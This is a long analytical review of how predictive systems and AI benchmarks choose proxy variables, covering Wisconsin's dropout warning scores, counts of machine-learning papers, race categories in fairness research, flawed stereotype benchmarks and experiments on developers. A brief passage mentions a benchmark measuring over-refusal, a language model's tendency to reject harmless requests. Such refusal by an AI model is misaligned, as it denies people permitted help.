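Predicting offenders' conduct from official records is also much older than machine learning. In the 1920s Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, used records of past parole violations to predict which Illinois prisoners were good prospects for parole. Whether a violation gets recorded, like whether someone gets arrested, depends partly on who is watching. Burgess was trained to study society, but he was working with the records the state kept to make a prediction the state wanted.

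### A dropout warning system built by a social scientist

From 2012, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which gave students in the middle grades a score from 0 to 100 estimating their chance of finishing high school on time. Schools were meant to use the scores to decide whom to help first, so the system used the risk of not graduating as a proxy for needing help.

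Knowles, in *Of Needles and Haystacks*, counts it as a strength that Wisconsin's dropout early warning system made accurate predictions "without expanding beyond mandated administrative data collections". This is an argument from computational convenience, and a fair one for a state agency, because any new variable would have meant more paperwork for every district. The inputs included attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test scores, along with race, gender and family income. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains that demographic attributes helped to compare each student with the most similar students possible.

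Knowles, who built the system, was trained in political science and was not a computer scientist. Knowles's *Complete CV & more* lists a master's degree in the subject from 2009 and a doctorate from 2015, and the first description it gives of Knowles is "social scientist".

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues checked the system against the records of about 215,000 students. Britton studies education, and the other three researchers are computer scientists. The team found that the scores sorted students well. About 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk.

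The scores underestimated nearly all students' chances of graduating, especially those of White students. Among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White students scored about 35 and the rest about 60. Both scores were in the high-risk category, which ended near 78.5, so the difference would matter only if a school ranked students within that category and helped those with the lowest scores first. It would then reach the White students before the others. But the gap existed across the whole scale, and closer to the cut-off it could have put students who were equally likely to graduate in different categories.

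Perdomo and colleagues do not show that using race as an input caused the gap, and they could not tell whether the system had widened inequalities in graduation. They recommend correcting the scores, and checking that correction requires knowing which group each student belongs to. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* similarly concludes that, in education generally, demographic variables do more for fairness when developers use them to test a model than when the model uses them to predict.

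Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the warnings helped students. Students just on either side of a cut-off are almost identical, but only those on one side get the more serious label, so a jump in graduation at that point is probably due to the label. Using data on 1,888 students near the upper cut-off, they estimated that a "high-risk" label instead of a "moderate-risk" one raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, which is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The estimate for "moderate" instead of "low" was 2.2 points, also compatible with zero. These estimates apply to students near the cut-offs and provide little evidence about the labels' effect on students with the very lowest scores.

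More fundamentally, they objected to scoring individual students at all. Students in the same school had fairly similar prospects, whatever their race, gender or test results, and five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues calculated that a list based only on facts about schools and districts would have directed help just as well, provided that the help worked for any student who wasn't already very likely to graduate. It would also have been cheaper. They add that education researchers had long argued from qualitative work that the obstacle was a lack of access to good schools rather than a shortage of predictions.

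One kind of social scientist built the system, and work by another kind pointed to a different design. A mainly technical team then made the statistical case for that design. This does not fit well with the view that technical people miss social structure and social scientists point it out.

In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction stopped publishing the scores. In a letter to districts, it said it wanted to explore tools that met the current needs of staff and students, and advised districts to rely on local data in the meantime. The letter doesn't mention race or accuracy or name a replacement, so it isn't evidence that the audit ended the system.

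### Why chosen failures cannot give a rate

Writers describe these systems because critics suspected a fault and found one, so a list of them cannot show how often any kind of team goes wrong. Suppose computer scientists alone built 1,000 systems, mixed teams built 100, and 5% of each group had serious faults. A complete list of the faulty systems would contain 50 from the first group and 5 from the second. Teams of computer scientists would account for 91% of the list, even though both kinds of team had the same fault rate.

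Lists of challenged systems are incomplete, because a company that shares nothing may never appear on them. The kidney equation was public, Wisconsin's state agency supplied data to researchers, and a hospital gave Obermeyer and colleagues its records. Medicine and government are probably more open to outsiders than most software firms are. They also employ many clinicians and social scientists, so failures by those professions may be easier to find.

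Wisconsin's system is only one case, but it is enough to refute a claim that people with graduate training in a social science never choose a target from the data at hand and miss a simpler way to direct help. It doesn't show that social scientists do this as often as computer scientists. Defenders of the remedy could say that Knowles was a quantitative political scientist, and that they meant someone who would have spent a month in the five schools. They may be right, but they would then be proposing a narrower remedy than hiring social scientists in general.

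A better test would be a project in which a social scientist was present while the team was choosing its variable and persuaded it to pick a different one. The new target for the cost software and the race-free kidney equation don't count, because both came after hospitals were already using the old versions. A project on gang violence that brought in social workers to interpret young people's posts is more promising, but a fair comparison would still require knowing what the computer scientists would have done without them.

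## What counts of papers, datasets and benchmarks show

Researchers can calculate rates by starting from a defined set of papers, such as all those at a conference, and recording how many have a certain feature. A list of failures cannot provide such rates. But these counts reveal less about the people in the data than a study of a working system does. They can show what authors write about, which aims they state and whether they explain their variables, but not, for example, whether a patient got the right care.

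### What leading papers said they valued

In an early count, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) took the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence and noted every quality that its authors presented as desirable. Authors praised performance in 96% of the papers, generalisation (working on new cases) in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. Authors named no social need for their work in 68% of the papers and argued rigorously for one in only 4%. They mentioned possible harm in two papers and discussed it in only one of those.

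Critics can reasonably cite these figures to show what the field rewarded at the time, but the figures are weaker evidence of what researchers knew or cared about. Birhane and colleagues chose these conferences partly because authors have little space and write to persuade reviewers, so a researcher who worried about harm might still have left it out. Many highly cited papers also present general methods, such as a faster way to train any model, so there are no particular patients or students to discuss. Employers may also have had some influence. The share of papers with an author from a company rose from 24% in the earlier two years to 55% in the later two.

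Birhane and colleagues did not compare computing with other disciplines, so economists and psychologists might discuss the harms of their methods just as rarely. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) lists that comparison as future work.

### Who writes about society

*Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025), a much larger and more recent count, does compare teams. It analyses 101,919 papers posted between 2014 and 2024 on arXiv, a public website for research papers, in the sections for artificial intelligence, computer vision, language processing, and computers and society.

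Markus and colleagues inferred each author's field from earlier publications, using a database that assigns every paper to a discipline. Authors with at least 90% of their earlier papers in computer science or engineering counted as computer scientists. Authors with less than 90% in any one broad area got two labels, so someone with 17 papers in computer science and 3 in sociology counted in both fields.

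To find societal content, the researchers had two assistants label 1,002 sentences by whether they touched on an ethical value, such as fairness or privacy, or a public issue, such as health or misinformation. They trained a classifier on most of those labels and ran it on the sentences in every abstract, introduction and conclusion. They also used a language model to identify each paper's main research question, and ran the same classifier on that.

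| Fields represented in the team | Societal sentences per paper | Difference from computer science only, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science only | 7.8% | – |
| Natural science or medicine, no social science or humanities | 13.2% | 3.3 points |
| Social science or humanities, no natural science or medicine | 20.9% | 5.6 points |
| All three areas | 12.5% | 5.0 points |

Research questions were societal in 35% of papers by teams with social scientists or humanists but no natural scientists, and in 8% of papers by computer scientists alone.

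The last column of the table adjusts for year, website section, team size and article length, which cuts the 13-point gap between social-science teams and computer scientists to 5.6 points. The gap also depends on the 90% rule, and it fell to 2.7 points when Markus and colleagues used 80% instead.

The assistants were told to count even a brief mention of societal content, such as the use of political tweets as data. A team may choose tweets because they are easy to download, so the measure can count a choice made for computational convenience as social concern.

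The classifier also makes mistakes, agreeing with the human labels on 94% of test sentences. If it was equally likely to misclassify technical and societal sentences, it would label about 6% of purely technical sentences as societal, which is most of the 7.8% it found for computer scientists. With a stricter cut-off, the figures were 4.3% for computer scientists and 13.3% for social-science teams. The difference between the teams therefore seems real, but the percentages themselves are uncertain.

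### Computer scientists' growing share

Computer-science-only teams wrote 49.0% of the societal sentences in these papers in 2014 and 71.2% in 2024. Over the same period, the share from teams with social scientists or humanists, but no natural scientists or doctors, fell from 25.7% to 3.8%. The remaining teams wrote about 25% in both years, so the computer scientists' gain was nearly equal to the social-science teams' loss. Some of that loss may come from how Markus and colleagues sorted teams, because a social-science team that adds a doctor moves into the category with all three areas.

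One passage in the paper contradicts a figure. The text puts the share of interdisciplinary teams at a stable 75% or so, while the caption of the figure says that computer-science-only teams wrote most of the papers in every year. The other results show which is right. If computer scientists alone had written only 25% of the papers, at 7.8% societal sentences each, and every other team had averaged just 12.5%, the computer scientists' share of societal sentences would have been

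(0.25 × 7.8) / (0.25 × 7.8 + 0.75 × 12.5) ≈ 17%.

That is far below the reported 49% to 71%. If they wrote 75% of the papers, the same calculation gives about 65%. The text has almost certainly swapped the two groups. It also puts the societal share of all sentences at 26%, which is hard to reconcile with group averages of 20.9% or less.

With the shares the right way round, computer scientists' average paper had about a third as much societal content as other teams' papers in 2014 and about four-fifths as much in 2024. This assumes that computer scientists wrote a steady 75% of the papers and that papers were of similar length. Teams made up only of computer scientists also wrote most of the papers with a strong focus on gender and race, although teams with all three areas focused on these topics more on average.

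Markus and colleagues offer three possible explanations. First, conferences have begun to ask for statements about social impact, although authors often skip these or describe only benefits. Second, researchers may have turned to applications as general-purpose models improved. Third, computational social science, which uses computing methods to study society, has grown, and its researchers may count as computer scientists because of where they publish.

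Whatever the cause, computer scientists now appear to take up social questions even without a social scientist on the team. But a team can write about a social question and still choose a poor variable to study it with, and Markus and colleagues did not examine variables. A team that uses students' requests for help to predict who needs tutoring would score well on both of their measures, even if requests are a poor guide to need.

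### Changing a project or joining one

Teams with social scientists could write about social questions more often because the social scientists changed the projects, or because they joined projects that were already about society. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 planned papers have a social question from the start, and that social scientists join 30 of these and 56 of the other 900 but change nothing. A social question would still appear in 35% of the papers with social scientists and 8% of those without.

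| | With social scientists | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Social question from the start | 30 | 70 |
| Other question | 56 | 844 |
| Share with a social question | 35% | 8% |

These are the percentages that Markus and colleagues found, and in this example the social scientists had no influence at all.

The adjustment for section and year removes some of this selection, but probably not all. For example, within the language-processing section, a sociologist is more likely to join a project on hate speech than one on grammar. The author labels make the problem worse because they are based on what people have published, not what they were trained in. A computer scientist who has always been interested in inequality and has published a few papers in sociology journals counts as a social scientist, even without having taken a sociology course. That person's next paper will probably be about society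 too.

Adjusting for a paper's section can also hide real influence. If a sociologist persuades her colleagues to study hiring instead of image recognition, they may post the paper in the computers-and-society section, and the adjustment then removes part of her effect. So the true effect could be larger or smaller than 5.6 points.

A better comparison would follow the same computer scientists before and after they began to work with a social scientist. The publication histories that Markus and colleagues collected might allow a rough version. That comparison still couldn't show who suggested the collaboration, and a computer scientist who seeks out a sociologist is probably already interested in society.

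### How fairness researchers divide people by race

Few counts cover variables directly. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined how researchers turn race into a variable. They read 60 papers that dealt with fairness and mentioned race, from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, a leading conference on fair algorithms.

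In 24 of the papers, race was not used as a variable. In another 12, the authors left the categories for later users to fill in. In the remaining 24, the authors used 14 different sets of categories. The most common set, used in 11 papers, divided people into Black and white or something close to it. None of these 24 papers used the exact categories of the US census, and only three explained how people of mixed race were classified.

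The choice of categories can decide whether a system looks fair. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 white applicants, 80 of 100 Asian applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. A researcher who compares white with non-white applicants finds an approval rate of 60% in both groups. Another who compares white with Black applicants finds a gap of 20 percentage points. Both calculations are correct, so readers need to know why each researcher chose those groups.

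Only 9 of the 24 papers with specific categories gave any reason for choosing them. Some of the reasons were good. For example, a study of face analysis used skin type because cameras' default settings suit lighter skin. Other choices were openly made for computational convenience. One team kept only the percentages of white and Black residents in each community, to make an exhaustive check "computationally tractable". Another had no data on race or any similar attribute, so it used the first yes-or-no column in its dataset as a stand-in. That may be harmless when demonstrating a new method, but it doesn't show how the method would treat real groups.

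These researchers worked on fairness and presented at a conference that draws people from many fields, so it is harder to blame the missing explanations on indifference to equity or isolation from other disciplines. Abdu and colleagues also cite research showing that biomedical researchers often fail to justify their racial categories, and the race term in the kidney equations is a familiar example. Abdu and colleagues didn't record what the researchers behind the 60 papers had studied, so the count can't show whether teams with sociologists explained their categories more often.

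The count has other limits. One person classified the papers, and authors may have omitted their reasons to save space. The conference has also become more self-critical since 2020, but *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) still found little attention to justifying the choice of categories.

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) makes a more basic objection, that fairness researchers reduce race to a single variable with a few interchangeable values. Explaining the column better would not answer this objection, because it would still leave out the history that made the categories matter. But a researcher who uses no categories cannot find the lender's 20-point gap.

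Fairness researchers often use the variables that come with an existing dataset. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, attribute the popularity of the COMPAS data on defendants to the practice of testing new algorithms on the data earlier papers used. This makes results easy to compare, but it also means that new papers rely on arrests as a measure of crime, which is open to doubt. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 280 experiments in 142 publications and found that researchers commonly dropped minority groups while preparing the data. Small groups make estimates unstable, which gives researchers a statistical reason to leave them out, but these may be the people a fairness test should protect.

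### Faults in tests for stereotypes

Language model developers also choose variables when they decide how to test a model. They usually use benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark score is a proxy for a construct such as bias or reasoning, and it can be as poor a proxy as medical spending is for health need.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four benchmarks that test models for stereotypes. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs score a model on which sentence or phrase in a pair it rates as more probable. WinoBias and Winogender test whether a model links "he" or "she" to the right person in sentences that mention someone's occupation. Blodgett and colleagues listed possible faults and checked samples of about 100 items for them.

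| Benchmark | Who wrote the items | Items without faults |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choosing a word | Paid online workers | 6% |
| StereoSet, choosing the next sentence | Paid online workers | 0% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Paid online workers | 3% |
| WinoBias | The researchers | 22% to 38% |
| Winogender | The researchers | 58% |

One item classed as a test of racial stereotypes begins with a remark about liking Norwegian salmon. Another compares a Scottish horse with an American one, which does not involve any oppressed group that Blodgett and colleagues know of. Careless writing explains only part of the problem. If items whose only flaws were slips such as typing errors also counted as sound, the share of sound items in CrowS-Pairs would rise only from 3% to 7%.

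Such faults can hide a model's bias. StereoSet's score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers the stereotype, and its designers consider 50% ideal. Suppose only 6 of 100 items are sound, and a model prefers the stereotype in all 6. The other 94 are so muddled that it picks each option half the time. It would score 6 + 47 = 53%, close to ideal, even though it preferred the stereotype in every sound item.

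The researchers who wrote their own items did better than the online workers, but they had an easier job, since official statistics show which occupations employ mostly men or women. Blodgett and colleagues recommend learning from social psychologists and involving people who have experienced harmful language, but do not report the training of the four benchmarks' designers. The comparison therefore cannot show that social scientists would have written better items.

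### How benchmark designers defend their choices

A broader review suggests that weak definitions and convenient data are common well beyond tests for bias. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts in machine learning and language processing assessed 445 papers from leading conferences. Each paper introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

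In 78.2% of the papers, the authors defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

Bean and colleagues also counted how many papers used convenience sampling, which here means taking test items from whatever dataset is easy to get. They found that 12.3% of the papers used only this method and another 27.0% used it in part, for a total of 39.3%. A later passage gives the total as 27.0%, so either figure could be right. To illustrate the risk, they describe a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam in which students may not use calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict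 how well it handles larger ones.

The review gives the best available estimate of how often designers rely on convenient data, though it concerns test items, not records about people. It covers only what authors reported, so some may have checked validity without saying so. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference. It has no comparison group, so it can't show whether psychologists who design tests use convenient items less often.

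The reviewers were computing specialists who used ideas from psychological testing. This is some evidence that technical researchers can learn to look for these faults, at least in other people's work.

### When a bias score measures reasoning

A reader can spot a missing definition in a paper, but finding out what a benchmark measures requires data from models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They adapted a method that two psychologists published in 1959. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, and should agree less with benchmarks that measure something else. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1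 when one order is the reverse of the other.

Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often agreed only weakly. Tests of knowledge, by contrast, agreed too closely with tests of reasoning, about as well as tests of the same ability agreed with each other. Li and colleagues describe a related fault in language research, where researchers have used nearly identical text-similarity scores to measure different and sometimes contradictory concepts.

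The design of a benchmark could affect models' rankings more than its subject did. A model's ranking for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its ranking for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its ranking for gender bias on another. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers also tended to rank models similarly, whatever they were meant to measure.

Desai and colleagues then looked more closely at BBQ, a widely used benchmark for bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be bad at noticing that information is missing. To see which explanation fits the scores better, they calculated

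average correlation with reasoning benchmarks − average correlation with other bias benchmarks,

ignoring whether each correlation was positive or negative. For BBQ's accuracy score the result was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. So the score was more closely related to reasoning than to other measures of bias.

Scores on a second bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, were more closely related to knowledge. In this test, a model uses details such as age, education, race and gender to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and it scores worse when its predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may therefore score worse. Whether that lower score is justified depends on whether fair predictions should reflect existing differences in income, and correlations can't settle that dispute about equity.

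Safety benchmarks may agree weakly because "bias" covers several things that need separate tests, so weak agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. General ability can also raise scores on many benchmarks at once, and Desai and colleagues did not remove its effect. At least one benchmark did well by their method. It measures over-refusal, a model's tendency to reject harmless requests, and it agreed much better with other tests of over-refusal than with tests of ability. The main results held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

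When companies release a model, its accuracy on BBQ is often the only measure of bias they report. A company could raise that score by making its model better at detecting missing information, even if the model relied on stereotypes as much as before when it guessed.

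## Experiments that change the developers or their tools

Experiments, unlike counts of papers and benchmarks, can show what the same developers would have done with better data, a warning or different colleagues. Researchers randomly choose which developers get such a change, then compare the results with those of the other developers. If there are enough developers, random assignment makes the groups similar in other ways, so a difference between their models probably comes from whatever the researchers changed.

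### Better data or better programmers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports by far the largest of these experiments. About 400 engineers each wrote a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from biographical details like those in a job application. Most of the engineers were taking a machine-learning bootcamp at a large university, where the task was graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. The engineers then applied their programs to 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew from an international survey of adult skills.

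The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four groups:

- The control group received training data that left out some kinds of people, as real data often do.
- A second group received data without this problem.
- A third received the control group's data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- A fourth received the control group's data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for the missing people.

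In the trial's registered plan, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the control group's data a "dataset of convenience". The people in it fitted stereotypes about who is good at mathematics, which put women at a disadvantage.

For example, suppose that half of 100 women score 300 on a test and half score 200, for an average of 250. If a dataset includes all 50 low scorers but only 20 of the high scorers, the women's average falls to about 229. A program that learns from these records will underrate women, whatever its programmer thinks of them. One correction is to count each high scorer 2.5 times, so that the 20 count as 50 and the average returns to 250. But the programmer has to find out or estimate how many women are missing, and can't do that from the dataset alone.

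Cowgill and colleagues found that biased predictions came mostly from biased data. Engineers with better data wrote less biased programs, and a third of the improvement came from extra effort. They spent more hours on the task and responded more to rewards, probably because an extra hour achieves more with good data. This complicates the argument about whether developers' training or their working conditions lead to poor models, because a manager who hands over a poor dataset may also get less effort.

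The researchers also found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code than other programmers. The comparison by gender is reasonably informative, since 29% of the engineers were women. The comparison by race provides little evidence about Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5% of the sample, or roughly 20 people across the four groups.

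"Mostly" also depends on how much the researchers skewed the data. If they had left out more of the women who were good at mathematics, the data would have accounted for more of the bias.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their scatter, but did little to correct the systematic error against a group. Engineers who understood the technical guide did reduce bias, but most didn't follow it, and the programs from this group were worse than those from engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had written in their plan that programmers might misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or apply them wrongly. The result shows that giving busy people a correct method can lead to worse work than giving them a simple warning. It doesn't show that teaching fails, because a short guide is much less than a university course.

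### Why averaging across groups helped

Women's programs were no less biased than men's, but combining men's and women's predictions improved them. Two men tended to make errors about the same people, so averaging their predictions did little to cancel those errors, while averaging a man's predictions with a woman's did more.

The arithmetic is simple. If two programmers' errors each have variance σ² (a measure of how widely they spread) and their correlation is ρ, then

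variance of the average error = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging two programmers' predictions removes a tenth of the error variance when their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and four-tenths when the correlation is 0.2. The second programmer can therefore help without being more accurate than the first, as long as they make errors about different people.

Averaging cannot remove an error that every program shares. If each program underrates women by 10 points, so does the average of any two. Even a team perfectly balanced by gender would therefore have inherited much of the bias in the control group's data.

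The researchers also formed these "teams" only in their calculations, so the result doesn't show how mixed groups discuss a task. Computer scientists and sociologists may make different errors, in which case averaging their predictions would help too, but the researchers didn't compare fields of training. They had also already chosen the target, a standardised test, which measures mathematical skill far better than medical spending measures health, so no engineer had to decide whether a proxy was good enough.

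### Pairs who talked it over

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) did let people discuss their decisions. They paired 54 software students at random and asked each pair to spend about an hour on plans for a bank's AI system that would assess loan applicants. The pairs read 24 short proposals for what the system should do and rated each from 1 (do not build it) to 4 (high priority). Three reviewers, one of them from the social sciences, had agreed beforehand that eight proposals would promote fairness, eight would threaten it and eight would do neither. One of the proposals that would threaten fairness was to flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

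Afterwards, the students privately filled in a form about themselves. The researchers compared 13 pairs that had at least one LGBTQIA+ member with 14 in which both students were heterosexual.

| Average per pair | At least one LGBTQIA+ member | Both heterosexual |
|---|---|---|
| Fair proposals given top priority (out of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky proposals rejected (out of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Total of these two (out of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
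| Fair proposals rejected or risky ones given top priority | 2.15 | 2.29 |

These results are much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The heterosexual pairs supported more of the fair proposals, while the other pairs rejected more of the risky ones. The overall difference of 0.42 per pair is only five or six ratings across 13 pairs, so one or two unusual pairs could have produced it. Magalhães and colleagues ran no significance tests because the sample was so small.

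The figures also suggest a narrower interpretation, that the pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member more often rejected risky proposals instead of giving them middling ratings, but approved about as many as the heterosexual pairs did. Of the eight risky proposals, the pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member gave middling ratings to 1.31 on average, and the heterosexual pairs to 2.29. Subtracting the rejections and middling ratings from eight leaves between 1.4 and 1.5 proposals with top priority in both groups.

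The researchers chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation only after the task, because that split gave groups of similar size. Waiting to ask protected the students' privacy, but it prevented the researchers from balancing the groups for other traits, such as gender or income. In their explanations, pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member wrote more about inclusion, while the other pairs wrote more about balancing social concerns against profit. This is at best evidence about demographic diversity, since all the students were studying software engineering or computer science.

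### When an easier target looks better

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment whose participants, unlike the engineers and the student pairs, had to choose a target variable. The 48 participants were science and technology students who had all taken at least a machine-learning course or tutorial. Using survey data on how the COVID-19 pandemic had affected university students, each had to build one model to identify students whose academic work had suffered and another to identify students whose mental health had suffered.

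The survey did not record either of these directly. For each task, the researchers offered ten yes-or-no answers, such as whether a student felt angry while attending classes. Participants could use one answer as the target or join two with "or", which gave 10 + 45 = 55 possible targets. Software trained a model for any target within moments and showed how well the model worked. The main measure was sensitivity, the share of students with the chosen outcome whom the model identified.

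Every participant used two of four versions of the software, one for each task:

- One version made no recommendations. Participants built their own targets and saw how well the models performed.
- A second listed all the targets, with the best-performing first.
- A third listed them by relevance to the aim and displayed a relevance score.
- A fourth displayed both relevance and performance, and put first the targets that no other target beat on both.

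A language model produced the relevance score by comparing the wording of each target with that of the aim. Its scores agreed with the judgements of four students about as well as the students agreed with each other.

Guo and colleagues found what they call "performance bias", the tendency to favour a target that a model predicts well even when it fits the aim less well. It appeared both when the software listed the best-performing targets first and when it made no recommendations. The table compares these two versions of the software with the two that displayed relevance. The figures are Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Values above about 0.8 usually count as large.

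| Versions compared | Relevance of the chosen target | Sensitivity of its model |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations, against relevance and performance | 1.16 lower | 0.84 higher |
| No recommendations, against relevance first | 1.14 lower | – |
| Best-performing first, against relevance and performance | 1.34 lower | 1.13 higher |
| Best-performing first, against relevance first | 1.33 lower | 0.84 higher |

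The missing figure is for a difference that was not significant in the simpler comparison but was significant in a second analysis that accounted for each person's habits.

The software also recorded the order in which participants examined targets. Those without recommendations began with highly relevant targets and gradually moved towards ones that were easier to predict. They knew student life during the pandemic at first hand, and minutes earlier they had judged which target was more relevant in each of 30 pairs of possible targets. So they had the knowledge they needed but gave it less and less weight as they saw new performance figures.

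Participants did not seem to notice the difference. Whichever version they used, they rated their final choice as "moderately relevant", and on average they reported giving relevance and performance similar importance. This is a reason to be careful with the interviews in which data scientists describe how they weigh validity against accuracy. It also supports Guerdan and colleagues' suggestion that data scientists favor accuracy partly because it comes as a single number, since participants insisted on relevance when it came as a number too.

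To check whether participants had simply chosen whatever raised the relevance score they were shown, Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a measure of relevance based on the participants' own comparisons, and found the same pattern. Sensitivity, however, can be high just because an outcome is common. If 80% of students had some outcome, a model that predicted it for everyone would identify all of them but be useless. Joining two answers with "or" always makes the outcome at least as common as either answer alone, so some of the drift may have been towards common outcomes rather than ones the model predicted better.

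"Bias" is also a strong word for a choice with no correct answer. The researchers told participants to consider both relevance and performance, and an easier target is sometimes worth having. Guo and colleagues themselves give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A warning 12 hours ahead would help doctors most, but a reliable warning 6 or 3 hours ahead may be more useful than an unreliable one at 12. The experiment does show that the software's display changed how people weighed relevance against performance, without their being aware of it.

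The relevance score would do little to keep developers from choosing some of the worst proxies. In the invented school, "asked for tutoring" is worded much like "needs tutoring", so software that compares wording would probably recommend it. The wording doesn't show that students in group B rarely ask. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their score can miss causes and context that an expert would see. They also expect experts to be less easily swayed by performance figures, but they didn't test any experts.

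Knowing the subject did not keep these students from drifting, so a social scientist who watched accuracy figures all day might drift too. But a colleague whose job was to keep asking about relevance might have the same effect as the score, and work better for proxies like the school's. About half the participants came from information science, computer science, biostatistics and health informatics, and the researchers didn't compare fields.

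### A short story and a toolkit

Other researchers have tried to change developers' habits directly. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, recruited 12 people who had worked in data science for at least five years, without telling them that the study was about responsible practice. Each spent about an hour building a model without help, then built a second at least a day later. One model predicted credit risk, and the other predicted income to help a state government allocate housing aid. For the second model, six participants first read a short text about unfair treatment, such as banks making worse offers to women than to comparable men. The other six used Aequitas, a free toolkit that shows how a model's errors differ between groups.

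The researchers watched for 12 good practices. The average number they saw rose from 2.8 to 5.7 among those who read the story, and from 3.7 to about 8 among those who used the toolkit.

Dong and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the share of a model's positive predictions that were wrong for the disadvantaged group by the same share for the other group. A ratio of 1 means that such errors are equally common in both. The average ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.18 with the toolkit and from 2.05 to 1.65 with the story, though the latter drop could easily be chance with six people. Accuracy hardly changed in either group, but the study was too small to rule out a modest loss. Toolkit users rated their effort 1.8 points higher on a seven-point scale than in their first session.

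Everyone worked without help first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Several of the 12 practices are ordinary good work, such as comparing different types of model or adjusting their settings. By the paper's counts, steps specific to fairness made up only about a third of the increase after the story and less than half with the toolkit.

Practice is less likely to explain the audits. None of the six participants checked a model's predictions for bias in the first session, but four did after reading the story, and all six did with the toolkit. However, the toolkit is made for auditing, and a text about discrimination gives participants a strong hint about what the researchers want to see. Participants also had no deadline from a manager, and Dong and colleagues accept that the effects could be smaller in a workplace where fairness competes with other goals.

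Three women in the study, all in the story group, said they could identify with the people in the text, and two of them said this made them pay more attention to fairness. Cowgill and colleagues had more than 100 women in their sample and found no sign that the women's code was less biased. Both findings can be true, because someone can care more about a problem and work harder on it but still lack the data or the technique to solve it.

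The researchers also switched off all AI assistance, including Google's Gemini, which made the participants' own habits visible. When analysts leave the coding to an AI model, a story might matter only if they put its message in the prompt, like the added descriptions in Zhang and Coston's test.

### Warnings about race and gender

Many companies sell tools that let people with no training in data science build a model by ticking boxes. In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) tested whether such a tool could steer its users away from unfair models. They recruited 48 people online and gave them ten minutes to build a model that predicted as accurately as possible which mortgage applications lenders approve. They analyzed the results of 34 participants, 17 in each of two groups, and excluded the 14 who failed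 attention checks or did not follow the instructions.

All participants could choose features such as income, loan amount, race, gender and ethnicity. Half of them saw a warning that their choice might introduce bias if they selected race, gender or ethnicity. After the model was trained, that half also saw a chart of how often it correctly predicted approval in each group.

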